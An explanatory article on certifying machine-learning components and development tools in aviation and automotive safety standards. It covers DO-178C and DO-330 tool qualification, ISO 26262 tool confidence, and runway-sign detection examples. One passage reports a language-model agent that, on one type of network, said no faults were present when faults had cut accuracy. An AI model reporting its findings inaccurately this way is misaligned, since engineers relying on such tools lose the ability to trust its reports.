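# Certifying machine-learning components in safety-critical systems: errors on unseen inputs and errors in tools

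## Two kinds of error: a model that generalises badly and a tool that malfunctions

Certification is the process in which a public authority decides, on evidence from the manufacturer, that a product such as an airliner is safe enough to enter service. For the software on board, most of that evidence concerns how engineers wrote and checked the program. This approach suits machine learning (ML) poorly, because a training procedure derives the model's behaviour from example data and nobody writes it line by line. An ML component is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from a trained model, including the software that runs the model. Manufacturers want such components for functions that are hard to program in the ordinary way. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of finding a runway in a camera image. No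 written specification could describe every way a runway may look, so engineers collect images instead, possibly millions of them.

A machine-learning component can give a wrong output for two different reasons. The model may fit its training examples well and still be wrong on other inputs, or a program that prepared, converted or compiled the model may have malfunctioned. Aviation's software standards, which date from 2011, were written with malfunctioning programs in mind.

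### From failure effects to objectives

European regulation, as paraphrased by Vidot and colleagues, requires avionic systems to perform their intended function safely under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. Industry standards supply the detail. Engineers work down from an aircraft function to the system that performs it, and then to that system's individual software and hardware items. Along the way they ask what happens if the function fails. The worst effect sets the design assurance level (DAL), which determines how rigorous the development has to be. DAL A applies to a catastrophic failure, B to a hazardous one, C to a major one, D to a minor one and E to one with no effect on safety. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that the system's architecture also counts, because it may mitigate a failure.

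The level therefore depends on the use, not the technology. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel put one neural network that detects airport signs into three hypothetical products. A device that reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them gets DAL D. A monitor that brakes the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, but that the pilot can override, gets DAL C. On a pilotless aircraft that uses the signs to help it steer, the network needs DAL B or A.

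The central standard for software is DO-178C, published by the American standards body RTCA; the European equivalent is ED-12C. It sets out objectives, activities that satisfy them, and the evidence an applicant must produce. The US Federal Aviation Administration recognises it as one acceptable way to comply with the regulations in the circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). More objectives apply at higher levels. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, count 43 objectives for verification alone, of which Level D requires only a small part.

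In a typical project, engineers first write high-level requirements, which state what the software should do. They refine these into low-level requirements, from which a programmer can write code directly. Reviews and tests check each stage against the one above it. Traceability links every requirement to the code that implements it, and every line of code back to a requirement. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests executed. Code that no test reached may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement or a function nobody intended.

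DO-330 deals with the software that engineers use on the ground, such as code generators and test tools. If they rely on a tool's output without checking it, a fault in the tool can introduce an error into the product or hide an existing one. The standard has its own complete set of objectives, graded in five tool qualification levels. Its committee wanted tools to be at least as dependable as the manual work they replace, according to *DO-330/ED-215*, a paper from AdaCore, which sells such tools. Tool qualification shows that a tool meets its own requirements, and only an output that departs from those requirements counts as a tool error.

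### What training produces

A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Supervised training sets the weights using labelled examples, such as photographs with the position and type of each sign marked. The training program runs an image through the network, compares the output with the label and computes a loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. Training produces a file of weights and a description of the operations that use them.

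Inference means running the finished model on a new input. The weights no longer change at this stage in the systems that Dmitriev and Vidot and their co-authors consider. Inference on an aircraft usually happens on a small embedded computer, whereas training happens on powerful machines with different software. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that subtle discrepancies can arise between the two. The model gets from the training machines to the embedded computer through a toolchain, the sequence of tools that prepare the data and train, convert, compile and test the model.

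Developers split their labelled data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose settings such as the size of each training step, and they set the test set aside until the end. They keep the sets separate because a model can fit the peculiarities of its training images and score very well on them while doing poorly on other images. For the runway-sign network, Dmitriev and colleagues divided 500 simulated images into sets of 55, 15 and 30 per cent.

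Write f for the trained model, x for an input, y for the correct answer and ℓ for the loss. The generalisation error is the expected loss over the inputs that the component will meet in its operating conditions:

r = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

The training error is the average loss over the n training examples, and the generalisation gap is the difference between r and that average. Nobody can compute r directly, because it covers every input that could occur, so it has to be estimated or bounded. EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* identifies the main challenge as guaranteeing adequate performance on unseen operational data when training used only a sample.

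### One missed sign, two causes

Take a camera system that has to read runway signs, and suppose that its requirements include fog. (If they excluded fog, a miss there would be a case of use outside the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to work.)

Suppose the training set contains very few foggy images. The training program computes every loss correctly, updates every weight correctly and saves the file intact. The model then reads signs well in clear air but misses one in fog. Every tool has met its requirements. The training program has to lower the loss on the data it receives, and that requirement doesn't mention fog. An applicant who qualified the program to the highest level would get the same weights. A single miss proves little, because the generalisation error is an average and even an acceptable component will miss some signs.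 The model is inadequate if its rate of misses in fog exceeds what the system can tolerate.

In the other version the data are ample and the trained model passes its tests, fog included. A conversion tool then rewrites the weights for the embedded computer and swaps two colour channels in the first layer. That layer multiplies the red, green and blue values of the image by separate weights and adds the results, in simplified form

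z = w_R·R + w_G·G + w_B·B

and after the swap it computes

z′ = w_B·R + w_G·G + w_R·B

which is exactly what the correct model would compute from an image with red and blue exchanged. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, use the same equivalence in the other direction, to cancel a fault in the image by editing the weights. For runway signs the consequence is easy to picture. Mandatory signs have a red background and information signs a yellow one, so the converted network behaves as though every sign were blue or cyan. It misses the sign in fog, and probably a good many in sunshine too. This time a tool is at fault, because a converter has to produce a model that computes the same function as the original.

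The order of the colour channels does harm only when it differs between training and use. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) reports that permuting the channels in both the training and the test data does not significantly change the results. Mismatches arise easily because the image library OpenCV delivers blue first by default, whereas the training frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch put red first (*Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking*, 2019). *ML-EXray* (2021) found that a wrong channel order cut the accuracy of image classifiers by 7 to 19 per cent. The software does not crash, and Li and colleagues describe the outputs under such faults as plausible. When the loss is near 7 per cent, an engineer could easily mistake a broken conversion for a mediocre model.

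It is hard to tell how often this happens. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) found that 48.4 per cent of faults arose during model conversion. In 4.1 per cent of those, or about 2 per cent of all faults, the conversion seemed to succeed but produced an unexpected model. Phone apps are very different from avionics, and the figure is probably too low because silent faults are counted only if somebody notices them.

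The two causes leave different evidence:

| Check | Too little fog in the training data | Converter swaps two channels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled foggy images through the trained model, before conversion | Too many misses | Nothing unusual |
| The same images through the original and the converted model | Outputs agree | Outputs differ, in fog and in clear air |
| Labelled images through the converted model on the target computer | Too many misses in fog | Too many misses in all weathers |
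| Tests of each tool against its own requirements | All tools pass | Converter fails, if the tests use coloured images |

Comparing the original model with the converted one is the natural check on a converter, and it takes little effort because it needs no labels. It cannot find the fog problem, however many images are used, because both models miss the same signs. It also misses a fault in an image loader that feeds both models, because they agree even when both are wrong. Accuracy tests on a developer's PC can expose the fog problem, but they come too early to catch a fault that a later conversion introduces. EASA's guidance covers these matters in separate numbered objectives, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise. LM-04 calls for quantifiable bounds on generalisation, LM-06 requires applicants to show that the step from training to inference does not degrade the model, and LM-03 covers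 the training environment.

The two kinds of error are hard to tell apart in one case, when a tool used before training malfunctions. When Dmitriev and colleagues reviewed the failures of their runway-sign network, common causes included too little training data for a particular condition and an error in the setup that generated the synthetic images, which made the marked positions of the signs imprecise. Training on such faulty data builds the tool's error into the weights. The error then appears as a high generalisation error, and comparing the original model with the converted one does not reveal it. If the same generator also labelled the test images, even the measured error rate is unreliable.

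### Traceability and coverage in a neural network

DO-178C does not, on its own, catch either a model that generalises badly or a tool that malfunctions, because a neural network's behaviour is determined mostly by its learned weights rather than its source code.

A reviewer can trace a hand-written rule, such as "if the sign forbids entry and the aircraft is moving, apply the brake", to a requirement. Tests have to exercise both the case where the brake comes on and the case where it does not, and a coverage tool exposes any branch that nobody tested. The code of a neural network, by contrast, is mostly loops that multiply and add. It runs practically the same instructions for every image and has no branch for fog. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a result in which one randomly picked input was enough for 100 per cent code coverage. A single photograph taken in sunshine would therefore give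 full coverage of the runway-sign software, even if the training data contained no fog or the weights had swapped channels.

Traceability fails in a similar way. The loops trace to a requirement to implement this particular network, but the weights do not trace to anything, because no identifiable group of them corresponds to "read signs in fog". DO-178C has a category that might cover the weights, the parameter data item, for data that affect a program's behaviour without changing its code. But the applicant would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. That is practical for a small configuration table, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network.

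They still argue that an ML component can meet every applicable objective at Level D. In their scheme the trained model replaces the low-level requirements, and the objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage do not apply at Level D. This reading of the standard is sound, but it works because Level D does not require the missing evidence. The case for the model's accuracy then rests on tests against the high-level requirements. From Level C upwards, those objectives apply and the evidence for them is still missing.

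EASA's proposed replacement is learning assurance, a set of planned activities that give confidence that errors in a data-driven learning process have been found and corrected, and that the model generalises sufficiently. It shifts scrutiny from lines of code to the data, the training and the verification of the result. Binding rules are not yet in place, but EASA has published detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness for comment as a proposed amendment.

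### Component, conventional tool, ML-based tool

Discussions of "AI in certification" often conflate three things that need different evidence. One is the ML component, which is part of the product and operates in flight, so its generalisation error is a safety issue.

Conventional tools build and check the model. *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, by Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues, describes AIDGE, a French platform that imports or trains neural networks and generates optimised code from them. Training programs, converters and compilers are conventional tools even though they process neural networks. Programmers wrote them, and their intended behaviour can be stated, so a departure from it is a tool error in the ordinary sense.

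An ML-based tool is a development or verification tool that relies on a trained model, such as a language model that writes test cases. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) applies AI to certification paperwork. Li and colleagues tested an agent, built on the language model Claude Opus 5.5, that looks for faults like the one in the runway example by reading a vision model's weights and running a limited number of images through it. The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and altered none of the 21 sound ones. On one type of network, however, it reported that there were no faults when faults had lowered accuracy by one to three points.

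When an engineering tool contains a machine-learning model, bad generalisation is also a tool malfunction. The software can run exactly as written while the model generalises badly to an unfamiliar case, so the tool gives the wrong output. That error reaches the aircraft only if engineers act on the output without checking it.

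## Deciding whether a tool must be qualified, and how strictly

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification only when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires, and nobody verifies the tool's output.

*Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint user group of RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, explains which tools need qualification. It is educational material, not official guidance. A tool that plays no part in showing compliance with an objective needs no qualification. A tool that produces requirements, architecture, code or parameter data also needs none if engineers verify those outputs independently of the tool. For a tool that can miss errors but not introduce them, verifying the output must include confirming the activity that the tool took over. When a checker finds nothing wrong with a program,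 for example, its output is an empty list, which engineers can confirm only by searching for errors some other way. All other tools need qualification.

Compilers, which translate source code into an executable program, usually do not need to be qualified. A compiler could insert an error, but the project's software and system tests run on the compiled program and so verify the compiler's output.

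Checking a tool's output often takes less work than qualifying the tool. Kornecki wrote *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (2007) for the FAA when the older standard DO-178B applied. He saw no incentive to qualify a development tool when verifying its output took much less effort and led to the same result. Vendors also rarely disclosed how their translation algorithms worked, so qualification was likely to fail unless the applicant had built the tool in-house. Qualification covers only one specific airborne system, so another project may have to do further work before relying on the same tool. DO-178B also restricted qualification to deterministic tools, which produce the same output from the same input in the same environment.

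### Three criteria and five levels

Once an applicant knows that a tool needs qualification, DO-178C sorts the tool by what its malfunction could do:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a verification activity and could fail to detect an error, and the applicant also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing something else. That may be another verification activity, or a development activity that could affect the airborne software.
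- **Criterion 3:** the tool could fail to detect an error, and the applicant claims nothing beyond the activity that the tool automates.

The criterion and the design assurance level of the software together give the tool qualification level:

| Criterion | DAL A | DAL B | DAL C | DAL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: might insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: might miss an error, and replaces other activities | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
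| 3: might miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

EASA and the FAA give the same values in their circulars, which include a table converting the categories of DO-178B into the new ones. The levels require very different amounts of work. The Forum for Aeronautical Software counts 76 objectives for TQL-1 and 14 for TQL-5, and most tools are TQL-5.

DO-178B had only two categories, development tools and verification tools. DO-178C split the verification tools into two categories. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains the split by describing DO-178C's successive verification steps as filters, each of which catches some of the errors that got past the others. Suppose a review misses one error in ten and a later test independently misses one in ten. One error in a hundred then gets past both. If an applicant replaces the human reviewer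 with a tool that is no better and also drops the test, one error in ten gets through.

Criterion 2 covers this situation. The applicant is claiming that the tool works so thoroughly that a whole filter has become useless, and at DAL A and B such a claim needs the stronger evidence of TQL-4. (One sentence in Pothon's guide connects the removal of a filter with criterion 3, which must be a misprint for criterion 2.)

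The credit that the applicant claims determines whether criterion 2 or criterion 3 applies, so the same tool can need TQL-4 on one project and TQL-5 on another. An applicant who lacks the evidence for TQL-4 can therefore qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim less credit. Pothon describes how the applicant can move up to TQL-4 later. The applicant uses the tool at TQL-5, continues all the other verification activities and records their results. If some of those activities never detect an error, the record can help to justify dropping them, and it supplements the TQL-5 evidence in an application for TQL-4.

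### A code generator, a proof tool and a coding-standard checker

Criterion 1 applies to a code generator that turns diagrams of a control function into source code, because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software. If nobody reviews the source code against the diagrams, the generator needs TQL-1 for DAL A software and TQL-4 for DAL D. If engineers fully review the code against the diagrams, the generator needs no qualification.

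Qualifying such a generator takes about as much effort as developing the airborne software itself, according to Pothon. In return, the applicant can claim credit for six objectives that reviewers of source code would otherwise have to satisfy, including compliance with the design and traceability to it. Engineers still have to analyse the worst-case running time and memory use of the finished code and confirm that the generator processed every input file.

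The credit for qualifying a code generator does not cover the diagrams it translates. Pothon writes, "What is in the model is in the code", where "model" means the design, not a trained network. A qualified generator turns a faulty design into equally faulty code, much as a qualified training program would still have produced a network that misses signs in fog.

The committee found it difficult to decide how far a qualified generator can also reduce testing. An appendix to DO-330 describes three scenarios. In the first, engineers write tests from the low-level requirements, as they would for hand-written code. In the second, they write tests from the higher requirements that the diagrams implement. In the third, they test the generator once, on a representative set of input files, and use those tests in place of the low-level tests of each new software version. The third saves the most work,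 but the applicant has to show that the one-off tests are equivalent to the ones they replace.

Cofer (2015), in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, suggests avoiding TQL-1 by leaving the generator unqualified and qualifying a separate program that verifies the generated code against the diagrams. The verifying program cannot insert an error into the code, so TQL-5 is enough. Under DO-330, the verifier must cover every verification objective that applies to the generated code, the unqualified generator must not be able to interfere with the verifier, and a single mistake must not affect both tools, which can happen if they share a library. Separate teams, separate development processes or different technical approaches help to prevent such shared mistakes.

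A model checker, a common type of proof tool, checks whether a model of the design can reach any state that violates a stated property. Cofer's example is the mode-selection logic in a flight guidance system. The properties include "exactly one mode active" and a rule that the vertical approach mode is active only when the lateral approach mode is. The applicant uses the results to show that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones and are accurate and consistent.

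If the applicant claims nothing more, the model checker falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5, even at DAL A. If the applicant also argues that the proof makes certain tests of the code unnecessary, criterion 2 applies and the model checker needs TQL-4 at DAL A or B. Criterion 2 also covers tools whose results are used to justify reducing development work. For example, a static analyser, which examines code without running it, might show that a division by zero can never occur, and a designer might then leave out the code that guards against it. Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, also places a model-testing tool under criterion 2 when engineers test a design model instead of verifying the code that a qualified generator made from it.

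Mathematical tools also need an argument that their method is sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when the property may be false. DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, requires this, and the evidence is typically peer-reviewed papers. A sound method can still have a buggy implementation, and the committee left that problem to tool qualification.

*Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) examines the obstacles to qualifying such tools. One remedy is to have the model checker output its proof as a certificate that a much simpler program checks step by step. The applicant then qualifies the simple program instead of the model checker. In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues produced a qualification package for Kind 2, an open-source model checker, and separately demonstrated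 that checking its certificates was feasible.

The coding-standard checker is easy to classify. It reads source code and reports any line that breaks the project's rules, such as those on naming or forbidden language features. Engineers claim credit for its output on only one objective, that the source code conforms to standards, so it falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5 whatever the DAL. If they wanted to stop reviewing the code for accuracy because the checker had found no violations, they would be claiming credit under criterion 2, and the checker's output would hardly support that claim.

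### What DO-330 requires

Any industry, not only aviation, can adopt DO-330 by defining its own criteria and deciding which of the five levels each one leads to. The level alone then determines the objectives, which the standard arranges in eleven tables. Ten broadly follow the tables of DO-178C. The other, T-0, covers the use of the tool, because qualification involves at least a developer who builds the tool and a user who relies on it.

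The process starts with the tool operational requirements, which describe what the project needs from the tool and can omit functions the project does not use. The developer then derives more detailed tool requirements from them, which must describe every function and feature. Operational requirements are straightforward to write when somebody can say in advance what a correct output looks like, but much harder to write for a program that trains a neural network or for a language model that writes tests.

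Many tools are commercial products that their developers designed before any particular project existed. DO-330 lets the developer write a general set of operational requirements, which the user then supplements. Pothon lists the typical division of the objectives in table T-0:

| Objectives in table T-0 | Who satisfies them for a commercial tool |
|---|---|
| Establish the need for qualification | User |
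| Define the tool operational requirements | Developer writes a general version, user completes it |
| Install the tool in its operational environment | User |
| Verify the operational requirements, and verify the tool against them | Developer |
| Validate the operational requirements, and validate the tool's behaviour in the user's environment | User |

A tool can pass verification but fail validation. For example, if a coding-standard checker correctly enforces all 80 rules in its operational requirements but the project's standard contains 81, the checker passes verification because it meets its requirements. Validation should expose the missing rule because it compares the requirements, and then the running tool, with what the project needs to earn certification credit. DO-178C has no equivalent step for airborne software because the engineers responsible for the whole system validate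 the software's requirements, whereas a tool has no such team to validate its requirements.

The user validates the tool in its operational environment, meaning the computers and setting in which engineers will run it. For an airborne program, the corresponding environment is the target computer on the aircraft. The developer's test environment should represent the user's but need not be identical. Because the user's validation is separate from the developer's testing, the user can assess a workstation upgrade without going back to the developer.

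A tool should also behave acceptably when something goes wrong, such as when an input file is damaged. The aim is to prevent wrong outputs, so stopping with an error message is better than carrying on and writing a file that looks valid but may be wrong. At the levels where robustness objectives apply, the tool requirements must identify failure modes and define the response to each, and testers then create those conditions and check the responses. A developer may instead define one general response without listing the failure modes, but testers must then write additional test cases to show that the tool copes with abnormal conditions and data.

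Tools also rely on software that their developers did not write, such as operating-system routines for handling files and allocating memory. Kornecki had already asked whether qualifying a tool meant qualifying the workstation's operating system too. DO-330 does not require this. It treats the routines as external components, which the developer identifies in the design description. At TQL-1 and TQL-2, reviewers check that the list of components and their interfaces are correct. At TQL-1, the tests must also exercise every external function the tool uses.

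None of this development evidence applies at TQL-5, where the user can treat the tool as a black box. The user mainly needs test cases showing that the tool meets its operational requirements. The user also keeps the tool under configuration control and checks whether any known problems affect the intended use. That check can be difficult if the vendor has not published a list of bugs. The Forum for Aeronautical Software points out an inconsistency in DO-330, where one paragraph calls for a separate accomplishment summary and configuration index only for TQL-1 to TQL-4, but a table in the annex includes TQL-5 as well.

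For TQL-4, the developer has to supply tool requirements that describe all the functions, give some detail about the architecture, and verify that the tool complies with those requirements. This requires information about how the tool works, which a user of a commercial product may not have. The change also affected tools that were already in service. EASA and the FAA allow applicants to keep using the old process for a DO-178B verification tool that now needs TQL-5, but applicants should requalify the tool under DO-330 if it now needs TQL-4.

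DO-330 applies a simpler version of the criteria, without criterion 2, to the tools used to develop another tool. A tool that could insert an error into the tool under qualification needs the same level as that tool. One that could only fail to detect an error needs only TQL-5.

### Tool confidence in the automotive standard

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Under Clause 11 of Part 8, which covers confidence in software tools, engineers first classify every tool they use in development and then qualify those that need it.

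The classification combines two ratings. Tool impact (TI) concerns whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. Engineers choose TI1 if they can argue that there is no such possibility and TI2 in all other cases. The scale stops there, and the standard has no TI3. Tool error detection (TD) expresses how confident they are that something will prevent or detect the malfunction and its wrong output. As Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* lists them, TD1 stands for a high degree of confidence, TD2 for a medium degree and TD3 for everything else. The two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL), shown here as in Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification*:

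| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3 the standard offers four methods:

- relying on confidence from earlier use of the tool
- evaluating the process by which its developer built it
- validating the tool, usually by testing
- developing the tool in compliance with a safety standard

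The standard recommends qualification methods based on the TCL and the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which ranges from A (lowest) to D (highest). Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 compliance should all EDA tools be TCL1* warns against treating TCL1 as the goal for every tool, because TCL2 and TCL3 tools are acceptable once engineers have qualified them.

*ISO 26262 - Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs* (Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues) shows how the TD rating depends on the surrounding process, using a small chain for testing car software. A test automation tool adds measuring code to the product's source and generates a test program, a compiler translates both, and an evaluation board runs the result. If the compiler mistranslates the product code, the outputs will very likely differ from the reference values, and the test will fail as it should.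 But the test may be wrong if the compiler mistranslates the test program, and a fault in the product can then go undetected. The automation tool might also report that the tests covered code they never reached.

Engineers can improve the ratings without changing the tools. They can add a check to detect errors after they occur, or a restriction to prevent them, such as forbidding certain functions of the tool. In the test chain, they could run all the tests once before release with a different compiler and a different coverage tool. This helps only if the alternatives are independent of the original tools, and two compilers for embedded computers may contain the same commercial component for reading source code.

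The same group applied its method to a real automotive project with 37 tools and 136 uses of them. Under the existing process, 11 tools were classified as TCL2 or TCL3 and needed qualification. After the engineers added some checks and restrictions, such as inspecting the log of compiler calls, only one did. The group assumed that qualifying a tool takes ten days, so avoiding ten qualifications saves about 100 days, but analysing 37 tools at the reported average of two days takes 74. Some of that analysis would have been necessary anyway, because the standard requires a classification. Most of the authors worked for Validas, which developed the software for such analyses. The result also depends on tool experts' judgement of which errors the checks would catch, and nobody inserted faults to measure how many the checks caught.

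*Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* describes ISO 26262 as an adaptation of IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. IEC 61508 has a simpler classification for tools that engineers use offline. The output of a T1 tool, such as a text editor, cannot contribute to the executable program. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it could miss a defect but not create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes directly or indirectly to the executable program. Slotosch and colleagues object that this scheme considers each tool in isolation and gives no way to avoid qualifying a T3 tool. On their reading, a compiler always needs qualification under IEC 61508, even though in aviation it normally needs none.

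### One model checker under both schemes

In *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2020), Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues used NuSMV, the open-source model checker from Cofer's flight guidance example, on a BMW system for highly automated driving. The system has two redundant channels and must activate a working fallback within 200 milliseconds of a failure. Seven connected state machines handle this, with more than 6,000 potential combinations of states. NuSMV checked whether any combination of up to two failures could violate the safety requirements.

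If NuSMV reported a violation that did not exist, engineers would waste time on it, but the vehicle would be no less safe. If it missed a real violation, the fault could end up in the car, so its tool impact is TI2. Schmid and colleagues decided that the tool needed qualification and chose validation as the method. They reversed the conditions in some specifications, so that a working model checker had to report a violation, and they planted faults in the state machines and communication links. They also limited who could use the tool. An aviation applicant would need TQL-5 for a similar use and would produce similar evidence. Such tests show that NuSMV can find violations of the kinds tried, but not that it never misses one.

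The schemes diverge when the surrounding process changes. In the following cases the TD ratings are illustrative, since a real project would have to argue for them:

| How engineers use the model checker | ISO 26262 | DO-178C at DAL A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing later in the process is likely to reveal a violation that it missed | TI2 and TD3 give TCL3 | Criterion 3, TQL-5 |
| Later tests have a fair chance of revealing it | TI2 and TD2 give TCL2 | Criterion 3, TQL-5 |
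| An independently developed model checker repeats every proof, and engineers compare the results | TI2 and TD1 give TCL1, so no qualification | At least one of the two probably needs qualification |
| Engineers cancel the later tests because of the proof | Back to TD3 and TCL3 | Criterion 2, TQL-4 |

ISO 26262 gives a separate rating to the chance of detection, which can change whenever engineers add or remove a check. Under DO-178C, the decision depends instead on whether somebody verifies the tool's output. Later tests of the software may expose a violation that the model checker missed, but they don't verify the proof, so the level stays at TQL-5. Repeating every proof with another model checker comes closer to verification. Cofer considers whether either tool needs qualification in that arrangement and answers "Probably".

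The DO-178C classification depends partly on whether tool errors are detected elsewhere in the process, although Slotosch and colleagues write that it does not. The exemption for compilers relies on later tests detecting the compiler's errors. An appendix to DO-330 also discusses lowering a tool's level if other activities would probably have caught the same errors, but the applicant has to agree this with the authority, and the appendix is not formal guidance. DO-178C mostly treats detection as a yes-or-no matter at the start, whereas ISO 26262 grades it. Cancelling the later tests raises the requirements under both schemes, through a special criterion in DO-178C and through the ordinary TD rating in ISO 26262.

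Aviation and automotive projects also consider the severity of a failure at different steps. In aviation the DAL helps set the tool's level, so a code generator moves from TQL-4 to TQL-1 as the software moves from DAL D to DAL A. In a car project the ASIL doesn't affect the TCL and influences only the choice of qualification methods. The two scales are also numbered in opposite directions, with TQL-1 and TCL3 as the most demanding levels. Reactive Systems generally puts its testing tool Reactis at TCL3, because in most uses at least one possible error is rated TD3. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* puts that company's similar test tools at TQL-5, the least demanding aviation level, for every DAL.

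With the automotive approach, a team that has a well-designed process can focus its qualification effort on the few tools whose errors would otherwise go unnoticed. But a TD rating depends on the team's argument for it, and "high" and "medium" confidence are not defined numerically. An optimistic team could overrate its ability to detect errors, arrive at TCL1 and skip qualification. This is harder under DO-178C, because the applicant has to point to an activity that actually verified the tool's output. However, the applicant may also have to qualify a tool whose errors the rest of the process would almost certainly have caught.

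## Where the tool rules fall short for machine-learning toolchains

DO-178C's three criteria for classifying tools work for code generators and proof tools. They are harder to apply to a machine-learning toolchain, because several of its tools handle only training and test data, which are never loaded onto the aircraft.

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, rebuilt the runway-sign reader for DAL C with two networks in parallel. They trained YOLOv2 in MATLAB on images from the flight simulator FlightGear, and Faster R-CNN with Python tools on images from the simulator X-Plane. At DAL C, criterion 1 leads to TQL-3, while criteria 2 and 3 both lead to TQL-5, so the main question is whether a tool could insert an error.

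### The chain, tool by tool

Some of the tools are specific to machine learning. Augmentation tools make extra training images by altering existing ones, such as by darkening them. A test harness runs the model on the test images, compares the outputs with the labels and computes a score. A neural-network verifier tries to prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a stated set, such as all slightly brighter or darker versions of one image.

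The table applies the criteria to a single network at DAL C. The classifications are one interpretation of the rules, and an applicant would need the authority to agree to them.

| Tool | What it could get wrong | Would anything downstream reveal it? | Criterion and level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and labelling | Loses images, or marks a sign in the wrong place or as the wrong type | Yes, if people label some test images again by hand; probably not, if the same tool labelled everything | No criterion fits literally; criterion 1 by effect, so TQL-3 unless people check the labels |
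| Augmentation and simulation | Draws fog that looks nothing like real fog, or writes labels that do not match the images | Tests on real images would; tests on images from the same simulator might not | As for labelling when it makes training images; criterion 3, TQL-5 when it makes test images |
| Dataset splitting | Puts near-copies of training images into the test set | Hardly anything, because the score improves | Criterion 3, TQL-5 |
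| Training framework | Updates weights wrongly, skips part of the data or saves the wrong version of the weights | Model tests reveal a large loss of accuracy, but may miss a small one | Criterion 1, TQL-3; no qualification if model tests count as verifying the output |
| Converter and compiler | Change the function that the model computes | Comparison with the original model, and tests on the target computer | Criterion 1, TQL-3; no qualification if engineers make those checks |
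| Test harness | Pairs outputs with the wrong labels, skips images or counts a miss as a hit | Only a repeat of the tests with different software | Criterion 3, TQL-5 |
| Neural-network verifier | Declares a false property proven | Tests might happen on a counterexample | Criterion 3, or criterion 2 if the proof replaces other work; TQL-5 either way |

The entries for splitting and testing are based on an analogy with a tool that produces test procedures from test cases. AdaCore gives such a tool as an example of criterion 3, provided that the applicant claims credit only for correct test procedures. A splitting tool selects test cases and a harness runs them, so their roles are similar. If the applicant also uses the harness's score to justify leaving the training framework unqualified, the claim extends beyond what the harness checks, and criterion 2 looks more appropriate. Criterion 2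 would raise the harness to TQL-4 at DAL A or B but would not change its level at DAL C.

The levels in the table do not reflect how likely an error is to go undetected. The splitting tool needs only TQL-5, although almost nothing later in the process would expose its errors. A converter that nobody checks needs the stricter TQL-3, even though most of its errors could be found by comparing two sets of outputs.

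### Verifying a file of weights

Engineers can verify a code generator's output by reading the code against the design, in which case the generator needs no qualification. A training framework produces a long list of numbers. An engineer can confirm that the list has the right length and that every entry is a valid number, which would catch a damaged file but not a bad model. Checking anything more requires running the model on labelled images, so verifying the framework's output can only mean testing the model.

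In the DAL C study, Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat the trained networks as low-level requirements and use tests to show that these requirements are accurate, consistent and in line with the high-level ones. Reviewers would normally check this by reading the requirements. The precedent is DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, which lets engineers simulate a design model for the same purpose if they show that the simulation cases, procedures and results are correct. To meet this condition, the team checked how well the test images covered the data requirements and had colleagues review the test procedures and results.

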